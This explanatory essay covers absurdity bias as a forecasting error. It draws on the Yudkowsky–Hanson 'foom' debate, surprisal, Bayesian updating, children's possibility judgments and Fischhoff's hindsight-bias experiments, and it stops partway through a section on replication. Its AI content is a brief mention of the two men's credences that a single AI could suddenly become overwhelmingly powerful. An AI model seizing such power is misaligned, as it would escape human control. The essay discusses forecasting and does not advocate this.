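# Absurdity bias: how surprising life and intelligence would have seemed in advance, and what this means for forecasting AI

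## The question and the terms it needs

Absurdity bias is the error of rejecting a possibility because it seems absurd, despite having better information to judge it by. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in 2007, mainly as a problem in forecasting technology.

One way to study the error is to imagine people making it about things that have since happened. An observer might have watched the universe for its first nine billion years or so and seen stars, rocks and gas, but nothing alive. Someone then describes a squirrel to this observer as a warm object that climbs, stores food for the winter and makes more squirrels. A second observer might have watched life evolve for billions of years without seeing a mind design anything, and then heard a description of a city. If sensible observers would have dismissed squirrels and cities, which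 both exist, then the sense that something is absurd is a poorer guide to what can happen than it seems to the person who has it, and perhaps a poor guide to what machines will do. People disagree about whether past surprises only remove a reason for dismissing claims about AI or also make those claims more probable.

### Where the question comes from

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) wondered what people are thinking when they object that something is absurd. He had noticed that people often raised this objection to projections of future technology, and more violently than usual. He thought the objection had a very poor record at predicting the future.

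The two thought experiments came a year later, in Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University. In late 2008 they argued in a long series of blog posts over whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the whole exchange as a book. By Hanson's summary of 18 November 2008, both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that long-term historical trends were only weakly suggestive of the future. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

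The next day Yudkowsky proposed that they check whether they disagreed about the past before discussing the future. He told the story of the first replicator, a pattern such as a molecule that causes more copies of itself to exist, and imagined a disembodied spirit who had seen only what came before. Even after watching a molecule copy itself, he wrote, this spirit would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in the account. Four days later, *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) did the same for human intelligence, in a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who know the whole universe up to that point but have never seen a mind.

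One reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, a comparison that rests on outward likeness. Yudkowsky granted that it was one: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." In another comment, he said that he did not expect the arrival of AI to resemble the arrival of human intelligence, and that he was choosing his analogies using knowledge the analogies did not contain. His main aim was to avoid absurdity bias by getting readers to appreciate how surprising intelligence, like the first replicator, would have seemed to someone without hindsight.

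The dialogue's aim is modest. By Yudkowsky's own account, it answers one objection to a claim but gives no direct evidence for the claim. A commenter who admired the dialogue similarly said that it makes clear that radical, even unbelievable change is possible, but does nothing to make it probable. Hanson could accept all of this and keep his estimate below 1%, since assigning even a small probability to something means accepting that it is possible.

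### Credences, heuristics and biases

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. A woman who thinks rain is 70% likely this afternoon has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Credences depend on what a person knows, so her neighbour, who has just looked at the weather radar, may have a credence of 0.95 without either of them being mistaken. One can check her forecasts over many days (it should rain on about seven in ten of her 70% days), but a single afternoon is weak evidence of their accuracy. The 1% and 10% figures in the 2008 debate are credences about something that will happen once or never, so they could not be checked this way. Hanson attributed the gap between them to a disagreement about which abstractions to trust.

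A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives a quick and usually decent answer. A bias is a systematic error. A traveller in a strange town who picks the full restaurant over the empty one is using a heuristic that will mostly serve him well. It misleads him when the crowd came off a tour bus. If he has seen the bus and still follows the crowd, he has let the rule override better information.

The absurdity heuristic is the rule of judging a claim improbable because it violates what is typical in one's experience. Yudkowsky, who credited the point to Hanson, stressed that a heuristic is not necessarily a bias. Hardly anything falls upward, so a person who rejects every report of an object doing so will be right nearly every time, but wrong about helium balloons. Absurdity bias is the error that results when someone uses the heuristic where it does not work or where better information should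 override it.

The word "absurd" has two meanings here, which a commenter under *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* distinguished. People may mean that a claim lacks surface plausibility, or that they give it a tiny credence, below 1% or below 0.1%. The commenter thought that surface implausibility is some evidence against a claim, but could never by itself justify so tiny a credence in a prediction about the distant future. This seems right as far as it goes. Everyone agrees that a squirrel would lack surface plausibility to an observer who had seen only stars and rocks. The dispute is over how low a credence that implausibility would justify.

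### Ways of predicting something new

Surface extrapolation means predicting that the future will resemble the past in its visible features, without modelling the causes. If a bath has been filling at two centimetres a minute for ten minutes, surface extrapolation predicts that the water will keep rising two centimetres every minute. A causal model is an account of the mechanism that produces events. For the bath, it would include the tap, the shape of the tub and the overflow hole near the rim, and it predicts that the water will stop rising at the hole, even if nobody has ever seen this bath so full. Causal models matter for the observers in the thought experiments because the observers could use them to derive outcomes that have never occurred.

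Yudkowsky's own example was Socrates drinking hemlock. One can predict his death from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from his biochemistry, because a substance in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Even someone who has never seen a poisoning could make the second prediction.

Surface extrapolation is often good enough. In the debate, Yudkowsky said he would not bet against someone who, in 2008, extended Moore's Law (the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip) to 2015. He objected to extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster than people, because the speed of human engineers' thinking had helped set the pace of the doubling. His rule was to be wary of extending a pattern past a change in the causes that produced it. Patterns can also break without a great change in their causes, and he noted that house prices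 rose for a long time and then fell.

An observer who has seen only lifeless matter and relies on surface extrapolation will predict more lifeless matter. Yudkowsky argued that extending earlier trends could not have predicted the first replicator, but that a causal model might have done so in principle. Atoms still behaved as they always had, and only their arrangement was new. He did not claim that he would have made this prediction himself, and thought it would have taken something close to godlike intelligence.

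A causal model can leave out the cause that turns out to matter, a weakness he partly conceded. He trusted his own models of this kind only for loose conclusions such as "things should speed up", never for a doubling time. He also found it hard to think of a historical case in which surface extrapolation and a rough causal argument had conflicted, which would have let him compare how well they did. The dawn of life can't serve as that test, because everyone who builds a causal model of it today already knows the outcome.

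A third approach, the outside view, is to forecast from the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen may go through the job step by step and arrive at five weeks. If six friends tell them their kitchens took between eight and fourteen weeks, then on the outside view they should expect something in that range, however good their plan looks. Yudkowsky agreed that this beats detailed planning where the past cases share the same causes and people tend toward optimism. He thought it failed for new kinds of things, because forecasters end up arguing over which past cases count as similar. An observer in a lifeless universe has no earlier replicator to consult, and an observer of evolution has only one precedent for a break of that size, the replicator itself, which is very little to forecast from.

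Hanson had a longer list of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He treated them as one series, each a jump to a faster rate of growth, and used the series to estimate what the next jump would look like. He also disliked dividing reasoning into surface and deep, and preferred to ask which abstractions are useful for which purpose.

### Three things called surprise

The claim that life or intelligence "would have been surprising" can mean that an observer would have assigned it a low credence beforehand, that someone would have felt astonished when it happened, or that it had a low objective chance, meaning a low probability given the physical set-up, whatever anyone believed. In ordinary cases, one of these can be true without another.

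Soldiers in a town fire a cannon every day at noon. Just before noon, a visitor who doesn't know this has a very low credence that a cannon will go off in the next minute, although the objective chance is close to 1. She jumps when it fires. A man who keeps blowing into a balloon until it bursts also jumps, even though he fully expects the bang. But if he tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the results, he feels nothing, though that sequence had less than one chance in a million of coming up and he would have given it the same credence beforehand.

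The thought experiments concern credence. Their observers are imaginary, so any astonishment at the first self-copying molecule is the reader's. A low credence does not show that the event had a low chance. The observer of lifeless matter may, like the visitor, be unaware of a mechanism that made the outcome likely.

Yudkowsky made a related point in the debate using the example of a car. A random arrangement of a car's parts would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind, but cars are routine once there are engineers who want to travel. He said that the intricate designs natural selection produces are likewise improbable relative to blind sampling but become probable once selection is running. Something as intricate as a squirrel could therefore have looked hopelessly unlikely to an observer who knew only blind sampling and still have had a fair chance of appearing on a planet where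 selection had billions of years to work. The car example does not address how likely selection was to start.

### Measuring surprise in bits

Credence has the advantage that surprise in this sense can be given a number. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability *p* that the person had assigned to it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

Surprise is measured in bits. Each halving of an event's probability adds one bit, so the number of heads in a row from a fair coin is a convenient scale.

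| Probability assigned beforehand | Surprisal | About as improbable as |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | one head |
| 25% | 2 bits | two heads in a row |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | three or four heads in a row |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | six or seven heads in a row |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | ten heads in a row |
| One in a million | 19.9 bits | twenty heads in a row |

An outcome that a person had thought certain carries zero bits, and one to which she had given a probability of zero would carry infinitely many.

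The measure came up in the debate when Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth jumps failed to continue. Hanson gave this a probability of between a quarter and a half, which amounts to only one or two bits of surprise. That is fairly little for someone who was basing a forecast on the series.

Surprisal also shows that some outcomes would barely distinguish Hanson's forecast from Yudkowsky's. Suppose Hanson's credence in a sudden takeover by a single AI is exactly 1% and Yudkowsky's is exactly 10%. If the takeover happened, Hanson would incur 6.6 bits of surprisal and Yudkowsky 3.3. If it never happened, Hanson would incur about 0.01 bits and Yudkowsky about 0.15.

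Any surprisal assigned to the squirrel depends on how finely one describes the outcome. The exact sequence of twenty coin tosses carries 20 bits, while "somewhere between five and fifteen heads" carries almost none. Any observer of the early universe, even one who understood natural selection perfectly, would have given a minute probability to a bushy-tailed rodent that buries acorns. It is fairer to ask what probability the observer should have given to a broader description, such as "objects that copy themselves and grow more intricate over time".

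## What the absurdity heuristic is and when it misleads

People use the absurdity heuristic when they reject a claim because it sounds absurd. Someone who deletes an email from a foreign prince offering to share his fortune is using it, and so is an observer who has seen only lifeless matter and dismisses the idea of a squirrel. Both reason in much the same way, but only the person with the email is right. Yudkowsky tried to describe in general when the heuristic fails, and psychologists have run experiments on some of the habits of thought that may contribute to it.

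### The mirror image of representativeness

People often judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, a habit psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Someone who meets a very tall stranger may guess that he plays professional basketball, although far more tall men work in offices. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic as the counterpart of this, in which people think an outcome is less probable the less it resembles what usually comes of a situation. The same person may assume a friend is joking when she tells him, correctly, that Muggsy Bogues played fourteen seasons in the NBA at five feet three inches tall. Both times he compares a man with his picture of a basketball player and forgets to consider how many people are in the group. The NBA has had thousands of players, so one very short one is not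 so strange.

Yudkowsky's examples of absurd events were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. These have little in common apart from sounding absurd. Water flows upward inside every tree, for example, but nobody has seen an egg unscramble itself.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people are more sensitive to absurdity when it would ruin a plan or might be a sign of cheating. A man who says he saw a little blue man will get some odd looks. If he says he is about to jump off a cliff because a little blue man will catch him, people will try to stop him. Yudkowsky was thinking of the violent objections to predictions about technology. He offered no evidence for the idea, but it makes some sense, because people who predict new technology often want money for it. For example, Lee de Forest, a radio pioneer whom Yudkowsky mentioned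 as a target of the bias, was selling shares.

### Why the heuristic usually works

Most claims that violate experience are false. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how children judge possibility, mentions the alchemists who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and the many inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines. An investor who dismissed all of these projects as absurd would have avoided losing money on them. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

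However, most claims that someone could make up at random are false, including the ordinary ones, so the heuristic is only informative if the absurd claims people actually meet are false more often than the ordinary ones. Suppose a newspaper editor gets 1,000 tips a year. Of the 900 that sound ordinary, 600 are true. Of the 100 that sound absurd, two are true. If she throws away the absurd tips without checking them, she will be right 98 times out of 100, which is good for a rule that takes no effort. But the two true tips she loses may be the best stories of the year. At her newspaper, a tip that sounds absurd has about a 2% chance of being true, and whether that justifies a phone call depends on how important the story would be.

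### Overriding it with a law or with evidence

Yudkowsky gave three circumstances in which the heuristic becomes a bias. One is when the person knows an underlying law. A helium balloon seems as if it should fall, because nearly everything else does. But a round balloon 30 centimetres across displaces about 17 grams of air, while the helium in it weighs between two and three grams and the rubber perhaps three more. The air therefore pushes it up harder than gravity pulls it down. Someone who can do this sum no longer needs the rule that objects fall, which held only because most objects weigh more than the air they displace. Yudkowsky thought people may still find it hard to attend to the sum until they see the balloon rise.

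He thinks the calculation should strictly override the absurdity. That is right for balloons, because the physics is simple and well tested. It is less clear for a long calculation that nobody has checked. If a student calculates that a car needs 4,000 litres of petrol to cross town, the absurdity of the answer is excellent evidence that she misplaced a decimal point. A commenter suggested that people distrust abstract reasoning for roughly this reason, because it seems more open to error and overconfidence than a direct sense that something is absurd. The calculation should override the absurdity when a mistake in the calculation is less likely than an exception to the surface rule.

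A person may also have good evidence without knowing any law that explains it. Yudkowsky's example was marginal spending on medicine, meaning a little more than people already get. If studies show that this extra spending has zero net effect, he wrote, and people cannot accept the result because medicine cures, they are showing absurdity bias. He cited no studies, so the example is hypothetical. Zero effect is also hard to establish, since a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Still, the example shows that a surface rule like "medicine cures" can seem to refute a claim it doesn't contradict, since antibiotics could save many lives even if an extra scan for a healthy person does nothing.

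People are right to ask for more evidence when a claim is strange. Thompson and Radell (2021) argue that an implausible treatment should need more evidence than a plausible one before anyone believes it has an effect. Bayes' rule shows how this fits with Yudkowsky's point:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A doctor who thinks an odd treatment has a 1% chance of working gives it odds of 1 to 99. Suppose a study then finds a result that is 20 times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't. Her odds should become 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. A second independent study as strong as the first should raise that to about 80%, and a third to almost 99%. If she has read all three and still says 1%, she is letting the treatment's apparent absurdity override the evidence.

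But if she had started at one in a million, the same three studies should leave her just below 1%. She could then update perfectly and still dismiss a treatment that works, and any mistake would be in her starting figure. So it matters a lot how low a credence strangeness alone can justify.

### When the regularities do not last

Even when nobody has better information, the heuristic can fail because the visible features of the world change over the forecast period. Yudkowsky wrote that the future is usually "absurd" in this way over intervals of fifty years. Someone in 1970 who judged predictions about 2020 by what was typical in 1970 would have done well on breakfast and weddings but badly on telephones.

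One commenter thought Yudkowsky had skipped the interesting question of which aspects of reality keep stable surface rules, and for how long. The commenter knew of some research on this, but not enough to support a statement as strong as Yudkowsky's. The complaint seems fair, because fifty years may be about right for electronics but is far too short for funerals, and a forecaster needs to know which of the two a prediction more closely resembles.

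This kind of failure also needs a different remedy. With the balloon, a person can replace the surface rule with a better answer. Someone in 1970 predicting the telephones of 2020 had little to replace it with, and could only become less sure. Yudkowsky claimed that people who cried "absurd" had done worse than if they had said "I don't know", but testing that claim would require scoring the historical record.

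### What known laws still rule out

Yudkowsky thought that some things are impossible. As far as anyone knows, he wrote, no event of the 20th century that would have seemed absurd in the 19th violated the conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A forecaster who has learned to ignore the strangeness of a proposed machine can still reject it if it would put out more energy than it takes in.

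A commenter replied that nuclear reactions do violate the law of conservation of energy as it stood in the 1850s, and that physicists now preserve the law by counting mass as a form of energy. This matters more than the commenter's word "nitpick" suggests. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 30 million joules, while fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion, more than two million times as much. A physicist of 1850 who added up every form of energy he knew would have said that uranium could not release that much.

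Something similar happened with the Sun. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the energy sources then known that the Sun had probably lit the Earth for less than 100 million years. The true figure is about 4.5 billion, because the Sun has an energy source that nobody knew about then. Thomson had allowed for that possibility.

Yudkowsky's limit therefore holds in a weaker form than he gave it. Energy has always been conserved, but physicists have had to add new forms of energy to their accounting. A perpetual motion machine is impossible whichever forms they count. If a claim only requires more energy than known sources can supply, it is safer to doubt it than to rule it out. Similarly, Goulding and colleagues describe the alchemists' goal of turning lead into gold as physically impossible. It is impossible by chemistry, but physicists have done it in particle accelerators,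 in amounts far too small to see.

### Telling it apart from similar errors

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported experiments with 877 people on a different heuristic, judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. The two heuristics often give the same answer, since strange things tend to have few examples. They differ on the little blue man, who is easy to picture waiting at the foot of the cliff with his arms out, though nobody expects him to be there.

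Status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, is different from the absurdity heuristic. A woman who stays for years with an expensive electricity supplier because it is the one she has may show status quo bias, even if switching doesn't seem absurd to her. A man who refuses to believe that hippos once lived in the Sahara is judging a claim about the past by what deserts are usually like, rather than trying to keep things as they are.

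An argument from incredulity runs from "I can't see how this could be true" to "it is false". A spectator argues this way if she can't see how a conjuror got her card inside an orange, concludes that it wasn't a trick, and so accepts the most absurd explanation, that it was real magic. The strength of such an argument depends on how well the person searched for an explanation. A commenter under Hanson's *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* (2007), the blog post that helped prompt Yudkowsky's, described arguing from what one cannot imagine as argument by failed search. By contrast, someone who follows the balloon sum and still expects the balloon to fall can see how the claim could be true but rejects it anyway.

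### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

In his post, Hanson asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are "easy to imagine". He was quoting Will Wilkinson, who had mocked Ross Douthat for using that phrase about the next twenty years of American politics and had suggested imagining a coming "robot gap" instead. Hanson gave no data either way, but psychologists had been studying the question since the 1970s.

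*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's season record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined event, but this made no further difference, so imagining the event seems to have been enough.

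Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked participants to imagine catching a disease. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and low energy, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The result suggests that people take their own difficulty in picturing something as evidence against it, although an inflamed liver isn't absurd.

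The same thing may happen when people think about very improbable events. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) reports two experiments in which mock jurors read murder cases where the defendant's DNA matched the evidence and the defendant claimed the match was a coincidence. The jurors appeared to give this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

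### Confusing the improbable with the impossible

In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children and adults whether certain events could happen in real life. Some were strange but possible, such as having a pet zebra, growing a beard down to one's toes or drinking onion juice. Adults accepted these about as readily as washing a car. According to Goulding and colleagues, children aged four to six mostly said these events could not happen. Eight-year-olds accepted more of them, but far fewer than adults did.

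The children had understood the question. They agreed with the adults that a person could eat an apple and could not walk through a brick wall. They also knew that someone reaching blindly into a bag of ten blue marbles and one red one could pull out the red one. So they accepted that a rare outcome was possible, but rejected events that were unlike anything they knew. Other researchers have since found the same denials many times, including among children in China and Iran.

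Later experiments tested what changes children's minds. Six- and seven-year-olds could explain how someone might come to own a peacock (from a pet shop, for instance) but still denied that anyone could own one. Explaining how a juicer works did not persuade children that a person could drink cauliflower juice when the example was apple juice, but it made them more willing to accept the idea when the example was pickle juice. They were also more likely to accept a pet zebra after hearing about a person with a pet elephant. A mechanism seems to help children mainly when it comes with a strange precedent, and an observer who had seen only lifeless matter would have no such precedent for life.

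Adults may also rely on precedent. In the study *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, participants read a list of 80 ordinary, unusual and impossible events and rated either whether each was possible or whether it was similar to events they knew had happened. The average ratings were strongly correlated, and the correlation remained after the researchers excluded events that people saw as totally impossible or extremely similar to known ones. A correlation can't show that people judge possibility by looking for precedents, but Goulding and colleagues give an example that is hard to explain any other way. Most adults think a person could live to 120 but not to 200. They have heard of people who lived a little past 100, but few of them know any biology that would settle the matter.

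Even adults judge some impossible feats to be harder than others. People agree that levitating a bowling ball by magic would be harder than levitating a basketball, which suggests that they still rely on everyday knowledge of weight when they imagine breaking the laws that make weight matter.

There are reasons for caution in applying this to adult forecasting. Time pressure makes adults more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but it doesn't have that effect with improbable events, so adults do not seem to start with the children's answer and then suppress it. The children's answers may also exaggerate how much they confuse the improbable with the impossible. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, compared what 335 two- and three-year-olds learned after seeing nearly identical events, and concluded that even at that age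 children can tell impossible events from improbable ones. Older children may also accept more improbable events when they can answer "unlikely" instead of a flat no, and forecasters who have to state a credence have the same option.

These experiments test possible ingredients of the absurdity heuristic, such as ease of imagination and similarity to known events, but not the heuristic itself. A direct test would present claims that sounded more or less absurd, with equally strong evidence for each, and measure people's credences before and after they saw the evidence. People would show absurdity bias if they updated less than Bayes' rule requires and fell furthest short on the absurd claims. Psychologists do not appear to have run this experiment, so Yudkowsky's account of the bias rests on examples and on a plausible resemblance to what psychologists have measured.

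### When may one stop checking?

Knowing when better information should override the absurdity heuristic doesn't much help someone who doesn't know whether any exists. Scott Alexander discussed this problem in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), a blog post he wrote after making fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, in his description, as long as Ireland. He had argued mainly that the plan was absurd. A reader expressed concern, and Alexander, who believes some things that many people find absurd, wondered whether he should have been more careful.

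His defence was that every argument relies on a sense of absurdity somewhere. Even if he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he had then looked into Saudi construction costs, he would have been assuming that the Saudis have no secret building technology. People have to question some of their assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of them.

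He thought a writer could stop arguing at the first point readers accept, and his readers already agreed that Neom was a bad idea. Where people disagree, laughing is not enough. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. He wanted to read sceptics' arguments against it, but he found them just calling the idea absurd.

Knowing when to override the absurdity heuristic is harder when you are thinking alone. Alexander accepted Yudkowsky's three cases, but thought they covered only the rare situations in which someone hands you clear facts. He wanted to know when to go and look for facts yourself, and called his own answer mediocre. He suggested making predictions and checking them, because if events you gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing things too soon. He also suggested reconsidering when someone you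 trust asks you to, and occasionally investigating something you are already sure of, since if everybody did this, somebody would happen to catch the mistakes.

Finally, he advised asking why a claim has come to your attention. Nobody needs to spend time on the idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058. Neom deserved scrutiny only because the Saudi government said it was possible, so Alexander had to explain why a government would waste $500 billion on an absurd idea. He found this easy, because he thought the king was a megalomaniac and people were afraid to disagree with him. But he disliked the method because it is close to Bulverism, the habit of explaining why opponents hold a view without first showing that it is wrong.

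His advice works well on a perpetual motion machine. If an inventor writes to ask you to invest in a wheel that will turn forever and power your house, his wish for your money explains the letter whether or not the wheel turns. You can reject the claim without investigating. If a friend you trust persuades you to take a second look, you will spend an afternoon examining the wheel and perhaps find a battery, but the conservation of energy already rules out the inventor's claim.

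Evolution is a harder test. Alexander's example of misusing the heuristic is a man who hears about evolution, says that monkeys can't turn into humans and refuses to think about it further. Suppose this man lives in 1860. Checking his past predictions won't help him much, because even if he is an excellent judge of harvests and horses, he has never had to predict anything like this. If he asks why the claim has come up, he can tell himself that Darwin wants attention or that naturalists dislike the Church. This is no harder to come up with than Alexander's explanation of Neom, but it leads him to dismiss something true. He would do better if a friend he trusted had read *On the Origin of Species*, or if he happened to choose evolution as the thing to look into that year, but both depend on luck.

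Someone deciding which absurd-sounding claims to investigate would need less luck if he also considered how much each claim would matter to him if it were true. A man who breeds cattle for a living has a good reason to spend a week studying Darwin's theory, even if he thinks there is only a 2% chance that it's right. But he can't decide by the stakes alone, because a swindler can always promise him a larger reward.

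## Hindsight bias and the loss of past surprise

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was. Readers who learned about Darwin at school can easily see that the man of 1860 should have looked into evolution. They may also feel that they would have done so in his place, which is much less certain. This matters for absurdity bias because people judge their sense of the absurd partly by how reliable it has been. Someone who once thought a thing absurd, saw it happen and then forgot his first opinion will trust that sense more than he should. Yudkowsky's thought experiments are meant to restore the surprise that readers have lost, so their value depends on how much surprise people lose.

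### The experiments of 1975

Psychologists can test for hindsight bias by randomly dividing people into two groups. The foresight group reads about a situation and estimates the chance of each possible outcome without knowing the result. The hindsight group reads the same account with the result added, and says what it would have estimated without knowing the result. The foresight group's estimates provide a baseline, since the two groups' average answers should be about the same unless knowing the result makes a difference.

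*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) calls this the hypothetical design. In the memory design, by contrast, the same person answers twice. She might guess that a piano has 50 keys, learn that it has 88, and later recall having guessed 80.

Baruch Fischhoff ran the first such experiments as a graduate student in Jerusalem and published them in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one experiment, students read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew the mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of 20 students estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups of 20 did the same after reading an extra sentence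 that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. The sentence was false for three of those groups, so Fischhoff could test whether false outcomes also swayed people's estimates.

| Outcome | Foresight group | Group told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

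Students who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than the foresight group did. The surprisal of a stalemate with a peace settlement was 3.0 bits for the foresight group and 1.9 bits for the students who thought it had happened.

Fischhoff repeated this with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons across all versions, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than the foresight group did, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The odds grew by a larger factor for outcomes that the foresight group had thought less likely.

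The reported outcome also affected how students judged the evidence. Students told that the British won rated the importance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those told that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 among those told no outcome. A student who believes the British won looks for a cause of the victory and finds it in a detail that other students consider less important.

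None of this yet proves a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something about how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, gave the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, a fair estimate of the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate for the next draw should go up (to 57%, if every mix was equally likely to begin with). The students may likewise have learned something about colonial wars.

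In his second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 new students an outcome for each event and told them to answer as they would have done had they not known it. If they had managed this, knowing the outcome would not have affected their estimates. But their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than the foresight group's, and higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

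Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome has changed their judgment. He also allowed that they might be aware of the change but unable to undo it, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, people who sincerely tried to judge as if they didn't know the outcome had little success.

The effect was uneven, though. In the second experiment, judgments about the Gurkha war showed almost no bias, averaging about one point across its four outcomes. Fischhoff could think of no explanation except sampling error.

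He thought people automatically fit an outcome into everything else they know about a situation, until the whole story makes sense. They may also reason backwards from the outcome to its causes. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost. A biologist who traces a squirrel's ancestors back to the first cells is in a similar position, since every ancestor she finds left descendants.

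### Forecasts people had really made

The students in these experiments had never predicted anything about the Gurkhas. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested whether people also misremember forecasts they did make, using President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Before the visits, Israeli students estimated the probability of fifteen possible results of each, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement with the Soviet Union on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they believed had happened.

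When recalling the probabilities they had given, about two thirds of the students erred mostly toward what they believed had happened. For events they thought had occurred, about three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they thought had not occurred, only 57% tended to remember giving lower ones, which could be chance. The first effect grew with time, from 67% of students after two weeks to 84% after three months or more.

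The original forecasts had been fairly good, except at the bottom of the scale. As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had given a probability of zero happened, as did 16% of those they had given 5%. Seeing events happen that they had called impossible should have made them trust their sense of the absurd a little less, but they had largely forgotten making those forecasts. Very few of the events they remembered putting below 30% had happened.

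Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who don't notice how often the past surprised them will go on being surprised. Suppose a woman gives an event a 30% chance, and after it happens she remembers having said 50%. She may resolve to prepare in future for events she gives a 50% chance, and then be surprised again by one she gives 30%.

Hindsight bias may contribute to absurdity bias by making people more confident in later judgments, but this link has less evidence behind it than hindsight bias itself. In his dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) wrote that psychologists had long supposed that hindsight bias has this effect, but that he knew of no empirical evidence for it and set out to provide some. The idea is plausible, but it is separate from the well-studied claim that people misjudge how surprised they would have been.

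### Results that everyone could have predicted

People often dismiss a scientific result as something they could have predicted. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied this reaction in three experiments. According to *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), all participants read how certain studies had been designed. Some then learned the results, while others considered the same results as possible outcomes. Those who knew the results called them less surprising and thought them more likely to be replicated.

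The second judgment is about the future. Someone who learns a study's result has more reason to expect the same result next time, so a higher estimate would not be a mistake on its own. But the other group was also imagining that the study had come out that way, so it should have given about the same estimate.

Yudkowsky drew on this kind of research in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that hindsight makes people undervalue how surprising scientific discoveries were, especially the ones they understand, because those are easiest to fit into what they already believe. Evolution may be a good example. Once someone understands natural selection, it can seem almost too obvious to need discovering, though for most of history nobody thought of it.

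### Does the effect replicate?

Psychologists usually report effects of this kind as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread around their group's average. If foresight estimates average 30%, hindsight estimates average 40%, and the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, *d* is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. It also means a ten-point shift produces a larger *d* when people nearly agree than when their answers vary widely.

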